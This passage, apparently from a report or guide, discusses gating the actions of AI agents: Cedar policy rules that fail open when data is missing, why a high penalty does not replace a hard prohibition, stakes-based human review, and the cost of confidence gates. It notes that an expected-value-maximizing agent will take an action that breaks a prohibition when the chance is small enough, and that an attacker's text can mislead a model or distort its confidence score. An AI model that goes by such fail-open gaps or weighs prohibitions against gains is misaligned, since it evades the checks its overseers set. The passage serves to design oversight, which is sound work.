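Missing data can make a hard rule fail open. According to its documentation, Cedar skips a rule if evaluating it produces an error. If the confidence score is missing, Cedar skips the rule that permits approval, so the agent can't approve the case. But if a rule that forbids an action needs data that is missing, Cedar skips that rule too, and any other rule that permits the action takes effect. The cloud computing blog One Cloud Please demonstrates this with a rule meant to block connections from outside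 an administrators' network. Outside connections lacked the field that the rule checked, so Cedar allowed them.

AWS's benefits example avoids this because the permitting rule also checks that income hasn't changed. If someone later added a rule that permitted small renewals without that check, a missing income record could let a case through. Cedar's designers chose to skip faulty rules because otherwise one error in a new rule could block every request. Cedar still reports the errors, so an agency could program its system to send any case with an error to a caseworker.

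It might seem simpler to replace hard rules with a very high cost of error. *SARC* shows why this can fail. Suppose an action gains G with probability 1 − ε and breaks a prohibition with probability ε, at a penalty of M. Its expected value is positive whenever

ε < G / (G + M)

With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $1 million, an agent that maximizes expected value will take the action if the chance of breaking the prohibition is below about 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers that limit but never brings it to zero. Taking such a chance may be sensible for an ordinary business risk. An organization needs a hard rule when it isn't willing to take the chance however large the gain, or when the law forbids it.

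### Should stakes alone decide?

A confidence score may seem unnecessary if fixed rules can sort actions by what is at stake. The AWS guidance on human review comes close to this view. It recommends fixed rules based mainly on the kind of action and what it affects. The agent may read data freely, but it needs one approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions and deletions. A language model may advise on the risk level but shouldn't make the final decision, because an attacker's text could mislead the model, just as it could distort a confidence score.

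Stakes aren't always obvious, though. When Turan had people label 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be difficult, the labelers agreed only moderately about which were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If the rules are written in advance, people at least have to settle such disagreements only once, and an attacker can't win an exception through persuasion.

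The larger problem is cost. The original retailer's 1,000 refunds a day are all financial transactions, and reviewing them all costs $8,000 a day with reviewers who are right 97% of the time. The confidence gate costs $5,000 a day at a threshold of 0.92. But the retailer could save just as much without a score, with a rule that lets the agent decide lost-parcel claims and sends everything else to reviewers. Scoring method A gives every claim of the same kind the same score, so the gate and the rule send the same claims to reviewers.

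A score is useful only if it separates cases that a written rule treats alike. Suppose a better score splits the 250 damaged-item claims into 200 that the agent gets right 97% of the time and 50 that it gets right 62% of the time. Reviewing all 250 costs $2,000, including the reviewers' errors. Reviewing only the 50 doubtful claims costs $1,000, including the agent's errors on the other 200.

A confidence gate can use both stakes and confidence, as long as a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that gives agents more freedom as their record improves, based on a weighted average of accuracy, safety and three other measures. Safety counts for 20%, so an agent with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would average 80, enough for the "trusted" level. To prevent this,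 AWS also sets a separate minimum for safety. In the same way, a confidence gate can apply the hard rules first and use the confidence score only for actions those rules leave open.

In Liu and Du's test of the sales assistant LoMASA, the hard rules missed 49 risky quotes. The system then sent 23 of these (47%) to the salesperson because its confidence score was low, compared with 34% of all the quotes that the hard rules had left open. Sending the same number of quotes at random would have caught about 17 of the 49, so the score probably helped, but only by about six quotes.
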